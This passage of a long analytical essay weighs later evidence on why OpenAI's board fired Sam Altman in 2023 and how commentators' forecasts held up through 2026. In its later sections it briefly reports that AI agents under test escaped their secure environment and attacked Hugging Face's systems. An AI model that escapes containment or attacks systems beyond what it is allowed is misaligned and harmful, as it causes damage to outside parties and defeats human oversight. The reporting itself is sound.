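OpenAI never released a full report on the review. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises and quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Current and former employees told the reporters they were shocked by how little the company had disclosed about the review. Altman said he believed all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had received oral briefings on it. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some board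 members said doubts about the review might make another one necessary.

Mowshowitz concludes from the article that the inquiry focused on possible crimes and was looking for a way to clear Altman. If so, its finding on safety is weaker than it seems, because misleading a board about a safety review is usually not a crime. Sutskever, whom WilmerHale interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers' independence but had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

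### What Toner said in 2024

Toner gave the first detailed account by a director at the end of May 2024. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) described her as breaking her silence. In addition to writing the Economist essay with McCauley, she made several specific allegations in an interview on the podcast The TED AI Show.

One was that the board had learned from Twitter about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. This concerns honesty and, to a modest extent, safety. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect a hit, so its managers may not have thought the launch was worth a board meeting. But directors whose job is to watch how a company releases AI would want to hear about a release from the company.

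She also said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies. That complaint is about honesty and conflicts of interest, not directly about safety. OpenAI said it had put the fund in his name temporarily.

The allegation most relevant to the columnists' guesses was that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Toner said this made it basically impossible for directors to know how well those processes were working. She gave no dates or documents at that point. Altman replied later that week that he disagreed with her recollection, and Taylor pointed to the WilmerHale review.

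Her testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September, *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), was more general. She said her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She complained that launch dates at some AI companies decided how much safety work people could do beforehand, and asked the senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way. She did not name OpenAI there or say that a rushed launch had led to Altman's firing.

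The testimony is about safety, but it is better evidence of why she thought boards need outside help than of why her own board dismissed Altman. She wanted independent audits because lawmakers otherwise have to rely on what companies say about themselves. The directors had been in much the same position, relying on what Altman told them.

### The books of 2025

Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey supplied some of the missing details in *The Optimist* (2025), which the newspaper excerpted that March. She reported that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a safety panel shared with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one.

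This allegation concerns both safety and honesty, and an outsider could in principle check it against the panel's records. OpenAI generally answered such charges by citing WilmerHale's finding that product safety had not driven the decision to fire Altman. That finding is compatible with Hagey's account, because the directors could have cared more about the inaccurate answer than about any danger from the two features.

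Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) connected Altman's character more directly with the future of the technology. She reported that Sutskever told directors he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". Sutskever was worried about who would be making decisions when OpenAI built something much more powerful than the products it was then selling.

In his deposition, Sutskever confirmed Hagey's account that he had been waiting for a board on which Altman's friends did not have an obvious majority. He denied the claim that he had expected the staff to cheer when Altman left. He had thought they wouldn't feel strongly either way, but they did.

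### Sutskever's memo

Elon Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman, and said the action he had thought appropriate was "termination". On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the directors' discussions.

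The directors had asked Ilya Sutskever to collect the evidence in his memo, and he thought the request most likely came from Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. If he was right about the request, the memo originated with him and D'Angelo, the two directors who had no clear ties to effective altruism, although Toner and McCauley had taken part in earlier discussions.

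Most of the memo sections covered in the published pages are about management. Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, and had neither accepted nor rejected demands from Dario Amodei, who later left to found Anthropic. In one section, which was also about safety, Sutskever alleged that Altman had misled Mira Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model, needed to go before the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release.

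OpenAI's lawyer then showed that Sutskever had little firsthand knowledge. The screenshots in that section had come from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion Altman had supposedly misreported, and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. His claim that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour came from Murati's account of a conversation with Brad Lightcap, and he had not checked it with Lightcap. The memo named several other people as possible witnesses, but Sutskever knew of no director who had talked to them.

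He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he had not changed his view of the facts. He confirmed his accusation even though he had financial reasons to soften it. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

The deposition also settles an argument from the week of the crisis. Employees had claimed in their letter that the board told executives destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever remembered Toner saying this, more bluntly than in the lawyer's version, after executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his own answer at the time was "definitely 'No'".

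OpenAI's lawyer also raised Toner's connections to Anthropic. Her former manager, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's Daniela Amodei. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea and remembered Toner as the most supportive director. In a public reply quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner wrote that she had not made the call with Anthropic happen, and that he was wrong to say the other directors were in favour.

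The merger talks are poor evidence of why the directors fired Altman, because they began after the firing, when the board urgently needed somebody to run the company, and ended very quickly. Any support for a merger does suggest that the directors were thinking about safety that weekend, since it would have given control of OpenAI's models to a company that advertised its caution.

Sutskever also testified that he left in May 2024 because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. This supports the decision not to count his exit as a protest.

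### The New Yorker and the test in India

Farrow and Marantz had access to Sutskever's material and to private notes by Dario Amodei. They wrote that neither collection contained a single decisive piece of evidence against Altman. Both collections described many small deceptions he allegedly committed, such as offering two people the same job, telling conflicting stories about who should appear in a live stream, and being evasive about safety requirements. Sutskever had concluded that such behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

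The best-documented safety incident was Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India, which went ahead without the required safety review. As McCauley was leaving a board meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said the breach was "just kind of completely ignored".

Microsoft, not Altman, skipped the review, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Those facts reasonably answer the charge that OpenAI endangered users, but they do not explain why the board heard about the incident from an employee on the way out of the meeting. The allegation concerns both safety and honesty, though the complaint against Altman himself is mainly that he did not mention the incident. He may have thought it unimportant. In that case, he misjudged what a safety-minded board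 wanted to know but did not lie.

An older dispute concerns the negotiations over Microsoft's first big investment in OpenAI. Amodei's top safety demand was to preserve the charter's promise that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, a careful rival that was close to building AGI. Amodei said that Altman agreed, that Amodei then found a clause letting Microsoft block mergers, and that Altman denied the clause existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman doesn't remember this. Amodei has direct knowledge of the negotiations, but he now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, which gives him a motive to tell the story unkindly.

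Testimony also revealed that Altman had privately agreed to step down as chief executive if Sutskever and Greg Brockman both asked him to, which alarmed the board when it found out. All three men confirmed the agreement, but Altman disputed that it was a deal for the job, and Brockman called it informal and "purely altruistic". Whatever its purpose, the agreement gave two managers power over the chief executive that belonged to the board.

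According to people on a call after the firing, the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception, and he answered, "I can't change my personality." Mowshowitz notes that Altman does not recall the remark but does not deny it. The remark sounds like a confession, but Altman might also have said it if he thought the directors simply disliked him.

### Under oath in Oakland

Musk's case against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft reached a federal court in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk claimed that they had betrayed the nonprofit he had helped to fund. His lawyers brought up the 2023 firing because it damaged Altman's credibility. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how they used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to cross-examine Altman. The witnesses were under oath, but lawyers for Musk, who owned a competing AI business, had chosen much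 of what the jury heard from them.

Toner has given the clearest explanation of any director. In video testimony reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), she said there was "no one single cause" for Altman's firing and that the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". She did not mention a dangerous model or a dispute over the pace of research.

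McCauley gave a similar account in her deposition, describing "buckets of concerns" that, according to Piedmont Exedra, were Altman's resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Unlike Toner in her short answer, McCauley connected these concerns to safety. She said the directors had begun to doubt that the nonprofit was really supervising the business, and they expected the stakes for AI safety to get much higher.

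Murati gave the evidence that Sutskever had lacked. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, reported that Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. According to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, she said "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. According to AI Directory's summary of her testimony, she had checked with Kwon, whose account did not match Altman's, and made sure the model went through the board anyway.

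This is the strongest allegation, because it comes from the person Altman was talking to and concerns a specific safety procedure. But by her account the procedure worked in the end. Altman might also have misunderstood Kwon, in which case his statement would have been a mistake rather than a lie.

Murati is also an awkward witness. She supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, took over Altman's job and then invited him back to the office. Field (2026) judged in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that her documents "mostly confuse her own story". The New Yorker reported that when Jan Leike complained to her about his team's missing computing power, she told him to stop pressing because the 20% commitment had never been realistic.

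When Altman testified on 12 May, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman replied "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He accepted that business associates had called him deceptive, but disagreed with testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. Molo cited seven former OpenAI officials who had said he was not trustworthy, DW reported. That number overstates the evidence a little, because Sutskever believed what Murati told him and the directors relied on Sutskever's memo.

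The court never decided who was right about any of this, including whether Altman had misled the board. Michigan Public (2026) reported that on 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. Fortune (2026) quoted her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, which makes an appeal harder. Molo told the Daily Journal he planned to appeal and stressed that there had been no finding on the alleged breach of charitable trust. Musk also said on social media that he would appeal, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

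### How the firing could be about honesty and safety

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers were paying $1,500 an hour as an expert, explained to the jury why the two subjects are hard to separate. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept that conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. Murati testified that the model did get its review, which contradicts part of that assumption. But Schizer's reasoning also applies to a chief executive who falsely says a model doesn't need a review, even if the review happens anyway.

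Suppose, for example, that a company launches 100 products and five of them skip a required safety review. If the chief executive tells the directors about all five, they can look into those and take his word for the other 95. If he mentions only three and says the rest passed, two of his 97 assurances are false. Once the directors discover one false assurance, they can no longer rely on the other 96 and have to check every launch themselves, which part-time directors cannot do for long.

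Nobody in the example has argued about how safe a product should be, and all the products may be harmless. The directors could truthfully say that they had not fired the chief executive over a disagreement about safety, but that they could no longer do the safety work they had joined the board to do. Emmett Shear's denial in the first week and Toner's later allegations are consistent in the same way.

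OpenAI's directors also had reason to worry because they had no reliable test for dangerous models. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, noted Toner's testimony that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. With loose methods and no agreed standard, the directors had to depend more on the judgment and honesty of the people in charge than they would have if they could ask for a trustworthy test result.

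Saying the firing was about safety can still mislead, because Sutskever, Toner and McCauley all put honesty or management first. Offering one job to two people would be a fault at any company, and a board elsewhere might have dismissed a chief executive for a long enough list of similar faults. Their testimony is better summarized as "the board fired Altman because it did not trust him, and it thought trust mattered more at a company building AGI" than as either "it was about safety" or "it had nothing to do with safety".

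### Which premises of November 2023 survive

| Premise in the commentary | How it stands after the later evidence |
|---|---|
| The directors wanted to stop a dangerous new system | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all gave other reasons |
| They objected to Altman's commercial haste | Probably part of the background, but not the stated cause |
| They could not trust him enough to supervise him | Strongly supported by sworn testimony |
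| The complaint about candour was a pretext for effective altruism | Contradicted by Sutskever's memo and Murati's evidence |
| The directors handled the firing badly | Supported by WilmerHale and by Sutskever |

Later testimony best supports the account that Ben Thompson passed on from Eric Newcomer's sources, that directors found Altman dishonest and felt unable to oversee him. Klein took a similar view in his first column, where he thought Altman had made the business hard for the board to control. Gary Marcus had told Will Dunn that the complaint was about Altman's expansion plans and his secrecy about them. There is much more support for the complaint about secrecy than for the one about the plans.

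Roose's description of a contest between two visions of AI and Brian Merchant's headline about the board's safety concerns need more revision, because both treated something the directors cared about as the basis for their decision. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson guessed that Altman's commercial emphasis troubled the directors, and they said it was a guess. McCauley's doubts about whether the nonprofit still controlled the business give their guess some support.

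Later testimony gave less support to the Daily Beast's theory that the charge about candour was a cover for ideology. A director with no known tie to effective altruism had written a 52-page memo supporting the charge, based largely on screenshots from an executive who was not on the board. Toner and McCauley did not invent the complaint, though their beliefs about AI may well have made them less tolerant of evasive answers.

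Later testimony strengthened Benedict Evans's charge that the board was incompetent. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not thought to interview the people named in his own memo. Those interviews might have helped the directors as much as Altman. Murati later confirmed the GPT-4 Turbo story under oath, and if Kwon had signed a statement in November 2023, the staff would have had the written evidence they were demanding.

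## 2025 and 2026: how columnists returned to the episodes and how their forecasts fared

By the time Elon Musk's case against OpenAI reached court in spring 2026, opinion writers had access to far more information about Altman's firing than columnists had in November 2023. Most didn't need it, because they were arguing about who should control AI companies. It hardly mattered to that argument whether the old directors had distrusted Altman's products or his honesty. The writers cared more that the directors had fired him and then failed to keep him out.

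### The firing as an argument about governance

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, drew on the firing most directly in a guest essay for Fortune (2026), published on the day Musk lost. OpenAI had been a nonprofit, then a capped-profit company, then a public benefit corporation, and its leaders had presented each form as a guarantee that the mission would limit the pursuit of profit. Gadinis argued that each had collapsed because OpenAI needed so much capital, and he called Altman's firing "the clearest evidence". He concluded that "the capital won"; Charlie Warzel and Katharina Pistor had reached much the same conclusion in 2023.

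He compressed the timeline slightly, writing that Microsoft and seven hundred employees had reversed the decision by Monday, although the board held out until late on Tuesday. But the later testimony doesn't weaken his argument, because he never claimed that the directors had acted to stop a dangerous product.

His remedy fits his evidence less well. He wanted companies to set safety policies through a documented process, make named senior officers responsible for them, and report on their own compliance to an independent board committee. Courts would then check whether the people in charge had taken the process seriously, as they already do when a board sells a company. But OpenAI's independent directors lost to its staff and investors in 2023. A committee with the same powers would face the same groups, who now have much more to lose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put OpenAI's value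 at $852 billion after the trial, about ten times the figure in the share sale that the firing had threatened. Court review is the new element in his plan, and it would help only if judges were willing to back a committee that had cost shareholders a fortune.

Gadinis thought Congress was too slow to do the job. According to AI Directory's summary, a Financial Times column also took the trial as a sign that AI companies cannot police themselves, but called for independent institutions that could intervene when a model became dangerous, without giving governments control of AI. The column cited Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models, as an example. That April, an Irish Times editorial (2026) had already called self-regulation "a dangerous myth" and compared AI with an unregulated financial sector. An essay in Verfassungsblog (2026), a constitutional law blog, treated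 OpenAI's change from charity to business as a lesson for readers in the European Union about the limits of regulation.

The trial is weak evidence for the Financial Times' argument. It showed that two rich men distrusted each other, which might also have happened in a well-regulated industry. The firing is better evidence, because the people formally responsible for OpenAI's mission tried to use their power and failed.

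Axios' *The death of AI idealism*, a news analysis written during the trial, contrasted the founding promises of OpenAI and Anthropic with their race for customers. It mentioned neither the firing nor the 2024 exits. When Anthropic tried to keep the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon blacklisted the company, and rivals accepted the terms Anthropic had refused. Greg Brockman, who had helped found OpenAI as a charity, acknowledged in court that his stake in its business might be worth more than $20 billion.

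"Death" suggests that idealism once guided OpenAI, and some of the evidence at the trial counts against that. Musk's lawyers questioned Brockman about a private journal he kept while the founders were discussing a for-profit arm, in which he asked himself, "Financially what will take me to $1B?", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. One line in a diary does not make the rest insincere, but it makes it less plausible that OpenAI suddenly abandoned its ideals in 2023 or 2024.

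### Whether Altman's character was the right subject

Nearly everything that was revealed after 2023 concerned Altman's honesty, so many writers made the story about him. Hayden Field of The Verge went further in *Musk v. Altman proved that AI is led by the wrong people* (2026), describing the witnesses as "a parade of untrustworthy executives" in an industry the public already disliked. Gadinis thought focusing on leaders' character was the problem. He wanted a system that did not depend on having the right billionaire involved, which is how both Musk and Altman had presented themselves.

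Kate Aronoff of The New Republic agreed with him about that, though she had more hope of regulation. In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, Aronoff (2026) argued that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their morals and opinions instead of rules for their companies. She has a point about the firing, which led to two and a half years of argument about whether Altman had lied to six or seven colleagues. But his honesty still matters to anyone drafting rules, because a rule that relies on companies to report their own failures does little if their leaders hide them. The testimony is therefore a reason to prefer inspections to self-reporting.

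The New Yorker's investigation of Altman also revived a comparison from Ezra Klein's 2023 column, which likened a company escaping its board to an AI escaping its makers. A technology executive told the magazine that watching Altman outmanoeuvre people during the board crisis had been like watching "an A.G.I. breaking out of the box". Mowshowitz quoted this and suggested that anyone who finds Altman so persuasive should consider what a much more capable intelligence could do. His argument and the opposite lesson that Benedict Evans drew in 2023 are equally weak, because Altman had loyal staff and Microsoft behind him.

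China Entrepreneur magazine's *How Did the CEO Dismissed for "Lack of Trust" Return to the Board?* (2026) treated the story as a management lesson. Published two days after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, it retold Altman's firing from Karen Hao's book and discussed how far any company should depend on one leader. It emphasized Altman's skill at raising money, which most of the arguments about safety leave out. Bill Gates had been unimpressed by OpenAI's game-playing programs and robot hand. He wanted a system that could read books and answer questions about them, and OpenAI trained a larger language model partly to persuade him to support Microsoft's first investment. Directors who remove a chief executive with that skill have to say who will raise the money next. NPR reported that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, less than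 two weeks after he resigned.

### What changed Newton's mind

In June 2024, Casey Newton had begun to find the safety argument tedious. In a May 2026 Platformer column on the Trump administration, he wrote that officials "should have taken these fears seriously all along".

The firing and the resignations had not persuaded Newton. His column was about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that the White House opposed the company's plan to give more customers access to it. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had spoken of a "doomer industrial complex". By the time of Newton's column, the administration was discussing a government review of new models before release. Newton disclosed at the top of the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic.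 Readers may want to allow for that, but the change in government policy was a matter of record.

Newton had found this kind of evidence missing from the employees' open letter in 2024. An official can test a model that can find thousands of security flaws, but a resignation is only a reason to ask questions.

Parmy Olson of Bloomberg Opinion wrote about the same gap in oversight before and after Mythos. In December 2025, Olson (2025) reported in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* that Rishi Sunak, who had convened the 2023 AI safety summit as prime minister, had told her that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate". He was satisfied that companies such as OpenAI were volunteering their models for testing. Five months later, Olson (2026) argued in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that government oversight was the one thing AI lacked, and that Britain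 was better placed than the United States to provide it.

Things had looked different in between, when Rohit Krishnan wrote *The AI vibe shift* for Freethink after the release of GPT-5, which disappointed many people. He saw "a collective waking up amongst the AI doomers". By then, companies had trained models with more computing power than the level regulators had once treated as dangerous. Some of these models were free for anyone to download, and nothing terrible had happened. Krishnan believed that engineers make technology safe as they build it, because nobody would use a car that sometimes blew up.

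His reasoning works for harm to customers. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that AI agents it was testing had broken out of their secure environment and attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face had not chosen to use those agents, so it could not have protected itself by refusing to buy them.

### The resignations that came after Leike's

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on training models for three years, mostly at OpenAI, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quoted him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes and were "locked in a race to get there first".

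Coxon's thread, like Jan Leike's in May 2024, was a short public statement, posted on leaving, that accused an employer of putting speed before safety. Reporters made the connection at once, and Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) placed him in a line of safety resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic. Leike's complaint was about one company's priorities and one team's computing power, which journalists could check. Coxon objected to the AI race itself and suggested that the answer might include a temporary ban on making models more capable, a view that company records such as budgets could not prove or disprove.

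He was also a different sort of witness because he had trained models instead of working on alignment, so nobody could say he had joined because he was already worried about AI. But he had been at Anthropic only since July, and he reportedly left before any of his shares there had vested. That meant he had less to lose than a longer-serving colleague, though he also had less money to live on afterwards.

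David Robinson's resignation is closer to Leike's in substance. Robinson had overseen the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, and he explained his exit in an Atlantic essay on 3 October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He wanted them to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. According to the Chinese technology site ifanr, he agreed with colleagues who had left before him but blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule. Leike had also complained about "safety culture". Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, introduced Robinson on NPR as the latest employee to quit over AI safety.

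In his most useful passage, Robinson says that OpenAI learns by releasing a product, looking for problems and improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. This is a direct reply to Tyler Cowen's 2024 advice to forge ahead and improve AI along the way, from someone who had spent three and a half years doing that. OpenAI responded that it was continuing to strengthen its safety and security.

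Ifanr quoted unimpressed internet users who thought that anyone leaving an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they owned and how many they had sold. Daniel Kokotajlo's exit in 2024 had carried weight because he believed it would cost him most of his family's wealth. By 2026 a long-serving OpenAI employee might be rich enough never to work again, and so might lose little by resigning on principle. That makes leaving weaker evidence of conviction, but it has no bearing on whether Robinson described the launches accurately.

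Two days before his essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. All three deny it, and Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026) write in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a guest essay for Fortune, that Korbak had been a contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. The three writers help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, and outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what information the researchers shared.

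Joshua Achiam, who had attacked the employees' open letter in 2024 while working at OpenAI, left the company in July 2026. After the dismissals, according to ifanr, he wrote that he still did not believe in unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets, but that OpenAI had told the public too little to justify such a damaging step.

### What the numbers can show

In *I Agree With Jacob*, a blogger who writes as paddo (2026) compared the audiences for three resignation posts. By 13 September Coxon's had 169 million views, against 6 million for Leike's and about 1 million for one by Mrinank Sharma, who had left Anthropic in February 2026. Views are a rough measure of readership because they count posts that appeared on a screen, whether or not anyone read them. But the ratio of 28 to 1 between Coxon and Leike is too large for that to explain.

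Paddo's explanation was that Coxon's colleagues had backed him, whereas earlier leavers had met with silence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Leike had not met with silence in 2024. Altman had answered that he was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do, so a chief executive's agreement cannot explain the difference. It was new, however, for an alignment chief to publicly estimate the chance of human extinction.

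In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) instead emphasized the circumstances. He wrote that people had been raising alarms for years with little effect, until the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's recent mathematical breakthroughs made the public more receptive. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, similarly thought that the message was old and only the public's willingness to believe it was new. On that account, Leike's warning failed to spread because ChatGPT did not frighten many people in May 2024, and the quality of his evidence mattered little.

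Surveys of experts don't help measure the effect of the two OpenAI episodes. The one Nolan cites, by the research group AI Impacts, polled machine learning researchers in 2022, a year before the firing. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI. The survey shows only that Hubinger's estimate was less unusual among specialists than it sounded to everyone else.

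None of these figures isolates the effect of Altman's firing or of the 2024 exits. To measure it, a pollster would have to ask similar groups of people the same question just before and just after each episode, and even then the effect might be too small to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that one adult in five followed the firing closely and that it changed the minds of a tenth of them, all in the same direction. Overall opinion would move by 2 percentage points, but two polls of 1,000 people each can easily differ by 4 points by chance.

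Thirteen people signed the employees' letter of June 2024. In July 2026, Nolan reports, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The two letters asked for different things, and the industry had grown. The Hugging Face attack probably persuaded more of the signatories than anything that happened in 2024. But Leike, Kokotajlo and the reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements may have made it easier to speak, since OpenAI had to stop threatening people's shares.

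Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that a warning of extinction also advertises a product's power, and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called the whole idea a story that the AI industry had imposed on the public. Max Read had said much the same after the 2023 crisis, and had doubted that Altman would sign another warning like the one on extinction. That forecast was wrong in substance, because in September 2026 Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow the improvement of AI models, as Millar (2026) recounts in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to sell shares to the public, so it is reasonable to suspect a sales pitch. But that suspicion does not fit Coxon, who had suggested a ban on the product, and it cannot explain the attack on Hugging Face,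 which was an event rather than a prediction. The sceptics can still fairly say that an attack on one company's computers is very far from human extinction.

### Roose on the "last vestiges"

Kevin Roose wrote in November 2023 that Anthropic's unusual legal form and the open-source movement were the last vestiges of an older, more cautious AI world. As a forecast of who would survive, this was badly wrong. Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 to list its shares, at a valuation that Nolan says could approach $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly hoping for more than $1 trillion. By then OpenAI had become a public benefit corporation too. Open models also survived, and Krishnan lists Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek among the companies releasing powerful ones. On this point Evans, who expected AI to become "more dispersed and less controlled", did much better than Roose.

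Roose also claimed that commercial pressure would overwhelm such structures from within, and this has held up better. The New Yorker noted that all but one of the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board of the corporation they are supposed to supervise. To overrule that board, they would mostly have to overrule themselves. In 2023, the nonprofit's directors had no separate corporate board to sit on.

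The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. It accepted a Pentagon blacklisting over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and a company's willingness to accept serious losses is the best sign that its stated limits mean something. But Coxon said that the company was racing, and Samuel Marks, who leads one of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Anthropic's legal form allows its directors to put the mission ahead of profit. OpenAI's directors failed to hold out against most of their staff and investors, and no public event has yet shown whether Anthropic's directors would do so.

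### Cowen on the dead movement

Tyler Cowen's claim that the AI safety movement died in May 2024 looked quite accurate for almost two years. Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term. In June 2025 his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Sunak had lost interest in regulation, and Krishnan could plausibly describe fear of AI as a passing mood.

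That forecast looks poor now. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the renamed institute early access to their models. That month the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, wrote in its newsletter *AISN #73* that AI safety had entered the political mainstream. The group has an interest in saying so, but events that autumn supported the claim. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called Coxon's thread "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill for a pause. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman themselves proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people.

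He could fairly reply that events revived the movement. Its arguments in 2026 were much the same as in 2023, and officials came to accept them because a model found security flaws and a series of agents escaped from tests. That is close to his own view that people deal with the dangers of a technology as they come up. But his column also predicted that companies would handle those dangers by improving their products, and the record of 2026 fits that prediction less well. Turner, Scorah and Koch point out that OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks. People learn slowly from a company's mistakes when the company decides who hears about them. To their credit, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated.

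### Klein on governments

Ezra Klein had concluded from the firing that only governments could make AI serve humanity, and he doubted they would. The sign that encouraged him most was Biden's executive order, which lasted less than fifteen months. The replacement that took shape in 2026 depends on companies agreeing to it. On 29 September, Brockman and executives of other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called its four commitments "morally binding"; one was to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. On 3 December the White House said, according to Reuters, that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

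Anthropic had already announced in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access like that of employees. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. These arrangements address part of what went wrong in 2023. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley said they could not rely on what Altman told them. An evaluator inside the company does not have to rely on the chief executive's word, but cannot dismiss him, as the old board could.

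| Who checks the company | What they can see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Mostly what executives told them | Dismiss the chief executive, as long as the staff accepted it |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Much of what employees see | Publish reports that Anthropic cannot veto, though it can require narrow redactions |
| Outside assessors at OpenAI, 2026 | What their agreed scope covers | Publish, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
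| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2026 | Models that companies agree to submit | Review them before release |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Still unsettled in early December 2026 | Still unsettled in early December 2026 |

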